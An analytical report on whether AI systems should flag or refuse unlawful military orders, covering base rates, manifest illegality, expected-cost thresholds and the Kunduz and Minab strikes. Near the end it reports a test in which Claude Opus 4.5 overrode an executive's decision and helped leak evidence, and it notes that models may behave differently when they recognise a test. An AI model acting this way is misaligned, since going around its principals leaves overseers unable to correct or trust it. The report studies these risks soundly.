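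A second check is most useful when it relies on different information from the first. A lawyer who can open the target file could correct a false alarm that every model without the file would repeat.

### Alarms in computer networks

Computer security specialists faced the same problem when they built software to detect intruders. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users and a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, so 20 entries in a million would come from an intruder. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

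Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for patterns of known attacks came close to the required rate, although he doubted how well those results would generalise. He concluded that such a system is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise intrusions.

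If most alarms are false, people could stop paying attention to them even when they have time to investigate every one. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. An officer who finds 21 lawful orders for every unlawful one among those flagged may well dismiss a correct flag.

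More recent data come from a security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that the center's network monitoring tool produced over four years. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks. The alerts also failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

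In the later part of the data, at least 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected the activity it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, outside testers whom the center had asked to probe its defences set off 2.7 million alerts. Their scans looked like an attack to anyone who did not know about the arrangement, just as a lawful strike can look like a crime to a system that doesn't have the plan. The researchers needed the center's own analysts to help identify these cases, and they still could not explain about 24% of the alerts. Another 27% came from real attackers who failed to break in, so the 0.01% figure depends partly on a strict definition of an attack.

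The comparison with orders holds where a system screens a large flow of mostly innocent events without the context that would explain them. It is weaker in other respects. There are far fewer orders than log entries, so a legal staff could probably review every flag. Investigators can also usually establish afterwards whether someone broke into a computer, whereas lawyers may still disagree after a full inquiry about whether a strike was lawful. That makes it harder to measure a system's false-alarm rate on orders.

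A single event is also harder to define for military orders. Axelsson acknowledged this difficulty in his own field, where he treated ten log entries as one event. A massacre might involve separate orders to surround a village, detain the men, bring trucks and open fire. A system that reviewed each order separately might find only the last one suspicious. Reviewing the whole operation would give it more evidence and fewer cases to judge. The base rate and both error rates would therefore depend on whether the system judged single orders or whole operations.

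### Spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, raises the same question about people. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed this screening using a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. The Council assumed a higher accuracy than it expected in practice and calculated the results at several thresholds.

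| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to catch 50% of spies | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| Set to catch 20% of spies | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strictest standard of proof, in the last row, clears almost all the loyal employees but also eight of the ten spies. The test would still classify more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, which is one reason the National Research Council rejected the percentage of correct results as a measure of accuracy. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for employee screening. The Department of Energy's polygraph programme later shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

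A failed result on the same test is much more likely to be correct when investigators use it on suspects. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, a threshold that catches 80% of the guilty would fail 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of the failures would be correct. The difference between 83% and 0.5% comes entirely from the base rate. A system that reviews every order an army issues resembles employee screening. One that examines a particular strike after survivors have reported a massacre is closer to a criminal investigation, and its flag would deserve more weight.

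The polygraph programme also shows that people can disagree about which results are false alarms when nobody has settled what a test is supposed to detect. Of the first 2,000 employees the department screened, 85 produced a suspicious result and were cleared after admitting minor lapses, such as telling a partner something they should not have. Officials said the programme was looking for serious breaches, which would make all 85 results false alarms, but some examiners seemed to count them as successes.

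Developers could blur the results of an order-reviewing system in the same way. In the example with 500 ambiguous orders, about 5.6% of the flags are right if a flag is taken to mean that an order is unlawful. If it is taken to mean only that an order looks doubtful, about 94% are right, because the ambiguous orders do look doubtful. A supplier could honestly report the higher figure, but a commander could not learn from it how many of the flagged orders break the law.

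In other ways a flag on an order is easier to use than a polygraph result. A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate and breathing, which anxiety can affect as well as lying, so the chart gives an investigator no specific fact to check. A language model can point to the latest imagery of grain deliveries, and an officer can then look for evidence of shells. The National Research Council also noted that a biopsy can follow a suspicious mammogram, but no more accurate test was available to follow a failed polygraph. A lawyer with the full file can often provide that second test for a flagged order, although secrecy or lack of time may prevent it.

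### What a mostly wrong flag can still show

A flag is still informative when precision is low. In the simple example, a flagged order is probably lawful, but the flag raises the probability that it is unlawful from 0.1% to 4.5%, a factor of about 45. The 209 flagged orders contain 9.5 of the 10 unlawful ones, whereas 209 orders chosen at random would contain about 0.2.

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an order is unlawful by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 95 to 2, or 47.5. The odds are 1 to 999 before the flag and 47.5 to 999, or about 1 to 21, after it. The flag is strong evidence, but precision is still low because so few orders are unlawful to begin with.

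In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. Whether a 4.5% chance justifies a response to a military order depends on the consequences of that response.

The absence of a flag can be informative too, but only if the detection rate is high. In the simple example, about one unflagged order in 20,000 is unlawful, compared with one in 1,000 before the review. With the polygraph threshold that catches two of ten spies, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

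A flag's value also depends on what its recipient already knows. In the example with ambiguous orders, an officer who knows nothing about an order should raise her estimate from 0.1% to about 5.6% when the system flags it. But if she can already see that the order is doubtful, she starts at about 2%, and the flag raises her estimate only to about 6%. If the system is working from the same partial facts that made her doubtful, and cannot tell which doubtful orders are unlawful, its flag should not change her estimate.

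## The case for judging only manifestly unlawful orders

One reply to the objections about missing context and base rates is that machines could follow the rule that applies to soldiers, who often lack context too. A private who receives coordinates and a time window has about as little information about the wider plan as a drone's control software, and if he objected to every order that looked suspicious, he too would usually be wrong. The law therefore lets him presume that his orders are lawful and expects him to refuse only when the illegality is obvious. Hardly any hidden fact could justify shooting a prisoner, so a system that flagged only orders that obviously unlawful would seldom need the commander's plan. Its stricter threshold should also produce fewer false alarms, although it would miss more unlawful orders.

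### What the law asks of a soldier

The modern rule owes much to the High Command case, in which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg judged senior German officers in 1948. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* quotes the tribunal's view that a subordinate need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality". He may presume that someone checked an order's legality before issuing it, unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary. The tribunal did not extend this presumption to orders that were criminal on their face, and it convicted several commanders for passing on one such order, Hitler's Commissar Order, which directed troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers.

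The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual bases its rule on this judgment. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the text, last updated in July 2023. The manual requires troops to refuse orders to violate the law of war that are "clearly illegal" or that they know are illegal. Its examples of clear illegality are firing on shipwrecked people and killing defenceless people who have submitted and are under effective physical control. The duty is more limited when a subordinate is not competent to judge whether an order violates the law of war.

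The Manual for Courts-Martial contains the president's rules for US military trials. Under the 2024 edition, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer includes five years' confinement in peacetime, and in wartime it is death. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defence under Rule 916(d), unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

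Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies mainly to war crimes. The United States has not joined the treaty.

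These rules are a compromise between two simpler ones, which Insco (2003) discusses in *Defense of Superior Orders Before Military Commissions*. Holding soldiers responsible for every unlawful order they carried out would blame them for judgments they lacked the information to make, but always excusing obedience would let people who knowingly committed atrocities go free. Insco argues that the presumption of lawfulness "effectively compensates for the subordinate's lack of information", while the officer who gave the order remains responsible. The rule therefore seems to suit a machine that has no information about the plan behind an order.

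### What the soldiers could see

An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of manifest illegality after the massacre at Kafr Qasem. On 29 October 1956, the border police imposed a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border with about half an hour's notice. Shmuel Malinki, a battalion commander, told his officers to shoot anyone found outdoors after five o'clock. When one of them asked about labourers who would come home unaware of the curfew, Malinki answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". A platoon at Kafr Qasem shot nearly fifty returning villagers, including women and children.

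The court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958. It held that illegality flies "like a black flag" above a manifestly unlawful order, obvious to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt. A technical or hidden defect does not make an order manifestly unlawful. Insco quotes the same judgment on the army's need for "total and unqualified obedience", so the judges evidently did not intend soldiers to debate ordinary orders.

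The men at Kafr Qasem did not need a lawyer or an intelligence file to recognize that their order was unlawful. They knew that the order's only reason for killing people was that those people were outdoors, and they could see that the people in front of them were coming home from work. Commanders in neighbouring villages who had heard the same briefing let returning workers through.

The Calley case arose from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which US troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Lieutenant William Calley claimed that his company commander had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, but the commander denied this. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. According to another War on the Rocks article, the court reasoned that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have recognised such an order as "palpably illegal", because the victims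 were "demonstrably unable to defend themselves".

Calley could see that at the time of the killings, but not at the briefing the evening before. His company had heard that an enemy battalion held the village and that the civilians would leave for market by seven in the morning. Anyone who believed this could have thought an order to destroy the enemy there was lawful. The troops found old men, women and children, and gathered many of them under guard before shooting them. A planning assistant given only the briefing might have had nothing to flag, while a system receiving video from a soldier's camera could have detected unarmed captives. An order can therefore be manifestly unlawful to the person who carries it out but not to the people or machines that handled it earlier.

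### Proposals for machines that refuse

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a political reason to care about this kind of refusal. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) quotes him as saying that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and reports his concern that fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily provide those protections. He was explaining his worry about swarms of autonomous drones, not proposing a drone that refuses. But someone who shares his worry could want machines to refuse illegal orders if they replace soldiers who might have refused.

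US doctrine already includes the possibility of such a replacement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor it, and leaves open the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

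In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that if a soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, an autonomous weapon must too. In one of their scenarios, a command system tells a humanoid robot to obtain information "by any means necessary". The robot should ask what this means, and it must refuse if the order requires torture. They also expect a machine not to have some of the fears that make soldiers obey, such as the fear of a court-martial or of looking like a coward.

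Grimal and Pollard then go well beyond the soldier's rule. Their robot would first authenticate an order, then continuously check distinction, proportionality and precautions. It would also compare the order with treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement, and look for motives such as revenge. If it found a problem, it could tell the commander, reject the order, or reject it and block similar ones. They suggest that these checks might have stopped the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, because the system could have detected the aircraft's civilian signal. They reject a rule limited to manifest illegality as too narrow because they want the machine to act like a military lawyer.

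In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would sit between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. Engineers would write the laws of war and the rules of engagement into it as constraints, and it would allow an attack only if some constraint required it and none forbade it. This reverses the soldier's presumption, because the robot would hold fire by default.

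Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents in general. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, summarises their proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that serve their principals regardless of the law "AI henchmen". Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without making them legal persons, and governments might have to certify an agent's compliance before using it in high-risk work.

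Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can yet make such compliance reliable. An agent that follows only the letter of a law may find a way around its purpose, but following the purpose requires the moral judgment that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. This is less of a problem for a ban on killing prisoners, whose wording and purpose rarely diverge. She also worries that a model may behave lawfully when it recognises a test but differently in use. This could be a serious problem for the narrow rule, since a textbook atrocity is easy to recognise as a test.

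These wider designs would catch more unlawful orders, but they would lose much of the narrow rule's benefit because they need more context. A robot that checks proportionality needs information about the expected military advantage, and one that checks whether an order is motivated by revenge needs information about why the commander chose the target.

### The facts inside a clear case

The law on the following orders is about as clear as the law of war gets, but even under the narrow rule, a system would have to establish some facts about the situation.

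| Order | Why it is clearly unlawful | Fact the system still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a prisoner | Capture puts a person hors de combat | Whether the person is a captive and is not attacking the guards |
| Fire on shipwrecked people | Shipwreck also puts them hors de combat | Whether they have stopped fighting |
| Torture a detainee | The ban has no exceptions | Whether the method would cause severe pain or suffering |
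| Give no quarter | The law forbids both the declaration and the killing | Whether the speaker is declaring that troops will take no prisoners |
| Destroy a cultural site | Treaties and customary law protect it | Whether the enemy is using it for military purposes |

An order sometimes includes the fact that makes it unlawful. If a commander writes "shoot the prisoners", the system can take her word that they are prisoners. The Commissar Order was this explicit. But a commander who expects the system to object could instead write "engage the three men beside the wall", and the system would have to judge from camera footage whether they had surrendered. A man with raised hands might be surrendering or signalling to someone.

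Base rates are a problem here too. Suppose that five of 10,000 orders to fire on people are directed at someone who has surrendered. A system that recognised all five, but mistook 0.5% of the other targets for people who had surrendered, would raise about 50 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false, even though it applied the correct legal rule every time.

Torture orders can be hard to interpret. Under the Law of War Manual, soldiers should not read an order as implicitly authorising violations, so an interrogator told to use "any means necessary" should use only lawful means. This protects the detainee. But a machine that only reviews the order could apply the same principle and not flag it, even if the commander meant torture and the interrogator understood her. It would be better for the machine to ask for clarification, as Grimal and Pollard suggest, provided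 that someone has time to answer.

The words alone may be enough to show that a declaration of no quarter is unlawful. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told a press conference that US forces attacking Iran would give "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’* quotes Oona Hathaway, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, who considered this an unequivocal violation. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy officer, said that an order to give no quarter would be illegal. Hathaway's point does not depend on whether Hegseth was giving an order. A system that reviews orders would still have to decide whether his remark changed the meaning of a later order to "keep advancing".

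Lawyers do not always agree on which orders are manifestly unlawful. When President Trump threatened Iranian cultural sites in January 2020, War on the Rocks classed the threat as manifestly unlawful if framed as an order, because there was no indication that Iran was using the sites for military purposes. Insco imagines an officer unlawfully ordering an artillery soldier to fire on a museum, and expects that a court-martial would probably not find the order manifestly unlawful. The cases differ, since Trump threatened cultural sites as a class, while the soldier might assume that his officer had a reason for choosing one museum. A developer who listed all "attacks on cultural sites" as manifestly unlawful would therefore probably misclassify the museum order.

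### From punishing soldiers to warning commanders

Courts developed the manifest-illegality test mainly to decide whom to punish. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) notes that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. He argues that the label "manifestly unlawful" matters only when a soldier is prosecuted for something he did and defends himself by saying he was following orders, and that it does not set the limits of a soldier's professional duty to disobey.

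The Law of War Manual partly contradicts Maurer. It requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, but also orders they know to be illegal, even if those orders look innocent to others. A person with reliable reports that a hospital contains only patients and staff could not simply presume that an order to bomb it was lawful. A planning assistant with access to intelligence may have the same reports. Limiting it to what an ordinary soldier would notice would make it ignore the evidence that should lead it to refuse.

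The reasons for the soldier's presumption apply to machines only in part. One is that it would be unfair to punish him for a mistake he could not avoid, which does not apply to a drone's control software because software is not punished. Another is that soldiers must carry out most orders promptly. This applies to a weapon that could refuse to fire, but it is a weaker reason to stop a planning assistant from adding a note to a draft. US policy makes a similar distinction for people. Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, listed a duty to refuse "clearly illegal orders" and a duty to report "potential violations", which sets a stricter test for refusing than for reporting.

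Countries also differ on when a soldier may refuse an order. Grimal and Pollard contrast two officers who objected to the Iraq war. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006. A US court-martial did not let him argue that the war was illegal, and he left the army with an unfavourable discharge. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a computing project that might have supported the war, ruling that German law protected his freedom of conscience. A developer could copy the rules that both countries share, such as the ban on killing prisoners, but would find no single rule for when soldiers may refuse other orders.

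The most serious problem with the narrow rule is that it would allow some unlawful attacks. In Insco's museum example, the soldier may go unpunished because a court can convict the officer instead. That division of responsibility makes sense at a trial, but a machine that applied the soldier's test would let the attack on the museum go ahead. It would also let an attack on a hospital go ahead if it accepted a commander's false claim that the enemy was using the building as a headquarters. Insco notes that a soldier who honestly believed such a claim would have a defence.

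A system restricted to obvious cases would usually allow disproportionate attacks too. Grimal and Pollard count breaches of proportionality as manifestly unlawful, but an ordinary person can rarely recognise one without knowing the anticipated military advantage. The system would seldom object to the division commander's strike on a warehouse beside forty families, though that strike might be unlawful.

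Official policy can produce unlawful orders that look routine. The United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs in 2025, and Maurer reports that most expert commentators considered the strikes illegal. But he finds nothing in the Manual for Courts-Martial's description of an order from a superior officer that a drone operator could use to recognize this. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors of such a strike would be much more clearly unlawful.

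The narrow rule would also miss many of the domestic orders that Amodei's argument brings to mind. The Insurrection Act, an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act's ban on using the army for law enforcement, allows the president to use troops when he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes ordinary enforcement impracticable. An order for a platoon to detain people in a city square could be worded the same way whether or not this exception applied, and its legality might depend on what the president had decided and whether he was entitled to decide it. The ban on stationing troops at polling places, which the Orders Project also reprints, is easier to apply. A system would need to know only that the building was hosting an election and that no armed enemy of the United States was attacking it.

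## The case that an uncertain flag can still be worth raising

A machine limited to manifestly unlawful orders would miss many less obvious violations. A second reply to the objections is that it should flag doubtful orders too, even though most of its flags will be wrong. On this view, whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. A flag that is usually wrong can still justify a quick check of the order, though perhaps not a more drastic response.

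### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose an officer is deciding whether to ask a legal adviser about a flagged order. Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful, given the flag and everything else she knows. If the order is lawful, asking causes a loss F, mostly the adviser's wasted time. If the order is unlawful and she does nothing, the loss is M, the harm that her question would have prevented.

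Asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because she wastes F only when the order is lawful. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Asking is therefore better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The same rule applies to any other response, with its own value of F. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm and an unnecessary question does 1. The officer should ask a question when the probability of illegality is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a mistaken outside report does 200 units of harm, the threshold for reporting is 200/1,200, or about 17%.

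In the earlier example with 500 ambiguous orders among 10,000, about 5.6% of flags were right. That is more than fifty times the threshold for asking a question but a third of the threshold for making an outside report. At 5.6%, a response is justified if each false alarm does less than about 59 units of harm.

The difference is easier to see over all 10,000 orders. The system flags 169 of them, of which 9.5 are unlawful on average.

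| Response | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about every flagged order | 160 | 9,500 | +9,340 |
| Outside report on every flagged order | 31,900 | 9,500 | −22,400 |
| Question about every order, flagged or not | 9,990 | 10,000 | +10 |

Asking about every order is barely worthwhile, because the base rate of 0.1% is almost the same as the threshold for asking. The flags are valuable because they let the adviser find nearly all the unlawful orders by checking 169 files instead of 10,000.

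These totals assume that the response always prevents the harm. If a question stopped only one unlawful attack in ten, M would fall to 100 units and the threshold would rise to about 1%, which the flag would still pass. This correction weakens the case for outside reports more. A strike may be over in minutes, while an inspector general or a legislative committee can take months, so a report will seldom save the people at the target. It may still lead to punishment or prevent later attacks. If a report averted a tenth of the harm, it would be justified only above a probability of 67%.

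For some responses, the result depends on invented estimates of harm. If a weapon's control software wrongly refuses to fire while soldiers are under attack, the refusal could lead to as many deaths as an unlawful strike, which would put the threshold for refusing at 50%. The case for asking questions is much less sensitive to the estimates. If a flag is right 5.6% of the time, asking a question is worthwhile unless it does more than about a seventeenth as much harm as an unlawful attack. Few questions to a lawyer would do that much harm, except in a firefight.

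The officer also needs a reasonable estimate of p, which requires a record of how often similar flags were right. She should ask about visibly doubtful orders even without a flag, since in the example about 2% of them are unlawful. A flag is therefore most useful when it draws attention to an order that nobody had doubted.

### What wrong flags cost

The most obvious drawback of an unnecessary question is delay. If each of the 169 questions took a lawyer twenty minutes, the total would be about 56 hours, which is modest for 10,000 orders. The workload would be much heavier in a fast campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). If half of the strike orders had been ambiguous and the system had flagged 30% of them, lawyers would have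 had 150 questions to answer, or 50 hours of work, in one day. An enemy ammunition convoy could leave before a lawyer reached its file.

People may also learn to dismiss the questions, as plant operators reportedly do with devices that give too many false alarms. If officers came to ignore nine flags in ten, the correct flags in the example would prevent only 950 units of harm instead of 9,500. That loss of 8,550 units far exceeds the 160 units of wasted time, so a bad question does harm mainly by making people less likely to take a good one seriously.

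A flag is easier to check, and less likely to sound like an accusation, when it is worded as a question about a specific fact. An officer told only that a strike may be unlawful has nothing to check, but if she is asked what the warehouse contains, she may be able to find out in a minute.

A mistaken outside report can do three kinds of damage that a question inside the headquarters usually does not:

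- It can expose an operation, as a report on the Calais raid would have done. Each additional recipient is another person who could leak the plan or whose computer the enemy could break into.
- It can accuse an innocent commander. An investigation may last months and damage her career even if it clears her, and other commanders may respond by avoiding lawful attacks that look bad on partial facts.
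- It can make people trust later reports less. An inspector general who has looked into seventeen lawful strikes may give little attention to the eighteenth report, even if that one concerns a massacre.

An enemy could also exploit a system that reports to outsiders. For instance, enemy troops might leave children's bicycles outside an arms depot to set off an investigation of the commander who ordered an attack on it. The same trick could lead a system that raises its doubts internally to ask a needless question, but an officer with the intelligence file could answer it quickly.

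### A doubted target in Kunduz

A system can be wrong that an order is unlawful and still be right that something has gone wrong, so a flag on a lawful order is not always the pure loss this report has assumed so far.

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. According to the investigation US Central Command published the following April, Afghan troops had asked for an attack on a building that Taliban fighters had captured from the Afghan intelligence service. When the aircrew entered the coordinates, their sensors pointed to an open field, because the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile and its targeting system had lost accuracy. The crew looked for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target.

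The crew had reasons for doubting this choice. After the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building. The crew noticed the mismatch and saw no hostile activity at the hospital. They asked the American controller on the ground for more detail, but he could not see either building, and his description seemed to fit the hospital too.

The gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, the register of protected sites. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' copy of the list, but nobody there noticed the match. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list almost instantly. MSF staff telephoned US forces about twelve minutes into the attack, but headquarters staff took another seventeen minutes to understand what was happening,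 and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

A system that flagged the order to attack the captured building as unlawful might well have been wrong, since Taliban fighters were using the building. It would have been right to warn that the aircraft was aiming at a protected hospital, and it could have done so without judging the commander's plans. Central Command found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but it concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF rejected the military's investigation of itself as insufficient and called for an independent one. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a system would be right to flag the attack as a crime, but a warning about the coordinates could have saved the patients either way.

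Kunduz also shows that asking is not enough if the question goes to the wrong person. The crew asked a controller who had no better view than they did, while the people who had the no-strike list did not realise there was anything to check.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that the attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

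The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In March, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reported the military's preliminary finding that Central Command had created the target coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance.

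The US has not published its full investigation. Hegseth announced a command investigation in March and promised that "we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By mid-October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

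The most detailed official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that US forces had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. It also said they had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without properly verifying it. Accounts of the US investigation instead emphasise the site's outdated classification, although both explanations could be true. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

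Most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They said that staff loaded the site, still wrongly classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials also said that some personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

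The error was already in the data, and these accounts do not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself or mistook it for a barracks. If the officials are right, the software contributed by speeding up the work and giving people a reason to think that a person or a machine had already checked. A further risk of relying on machines to raise doubts is that staff may treat the absence of a flag as clearance. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many of its flags were wrong.

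A timely question about the school would have been easy to answer. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Cohen and colleagues found that imagery from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. The Associated Press, as quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), reported that online maps labelled the building as a school and that the school had a website with information about pupils and teachers. Without seeing the campaign plan, a system could have flagged that the classification predated the fence and that the building's current use needed checking. An analyst could have searched for the answer in minutes, and because the strike was planned in advance, the check need not have interrupted a firefight.

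Even so, someone had to receive the question and act on it. One analyst had correctly noticed and recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the record changed nothing. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a team's usual checks would have raised doubts about it.

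With so few reviewers, flags could at least have helped them decide where to look first. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each, in daily eight-hour shifts, would take ten people nearly two weeks and one person more than four months. If software had flagged the 50 targets with the most suspicious mismatches between old classifications and new images, ten people could have checked those in a day.

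If the UN mission is right, the Minab attack was unlawful, and flagging the order as unlawful would have been correct. If the US staff had taken every feasible precaution and still made an honest mistake, the same flag would have been a false alarm about the law. In either case, the building was a school, and asking about its use could have kept it off the target list.

However, people investigated Kunduz and Minab because the strikes ended in disaster, so the two cases are not a random sample. Nobody has counted how many sound strikes would have prompted similar questions about fences, coordinates or old files. The two cases are good evidence that overlooking a problem can do enormous harm and that the missing fact can be easy to find, but we can't infer much from them about how often a flag would be right.

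### What developers say about reporting to outsiders

Anthropic has published more than most developers about whether a model should report wrongdoing. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have, ranks support for human oversight above broader ethics, partly because current models may act badly through mistaken beliefs or a limited understanding of context. This means Claude should not undermine people whose proper role is to check or stop it, but it does not require blind obedience.

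In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic accepted that Claude might in principle report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had exhausted other options. But the company wanted Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment was not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society had made no arrangements for such reports. The first two reasons fit the threshold rule closely, since poor judgment means a low p and serious mistakes mean a high F. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it does not settle what a military version would do.

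Models do not always follow this policy in tests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional Anthropic, with instructions that included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting safety results for a model the company was about to release and took them to a simulated Amodei, the chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him the decision was his, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

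Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, who led the research, asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the model to arrange. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The test therefore does not show how often a deployed model would act this way, but it does show that a model can treat a superior's explanation as a reason to bypass him, even though it cannot tell whether he has facts it lacks. A model would face the same difficulty with a commander who says a raid has a secret purpose.

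Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models, describe similar behaviour. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting inside AI companies, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic saw whistleblowing only in test scenarios where an organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm, and still considered the behaviour unintended. It advised against giving these models powerful tools where they would see information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing. A planning assistant with access to strike files would often see such information.

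The essay argues for the opposite policy. It proposes that AI companies train the systems they already use for other work to report misconduct, such as theft or breaches of safety rules, through authorised channels. In one of its examples, an assistant notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It first checks the records, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. The check takes little effort and spares other people a false alarm. A military system could do the same if it had access to the relevant records.

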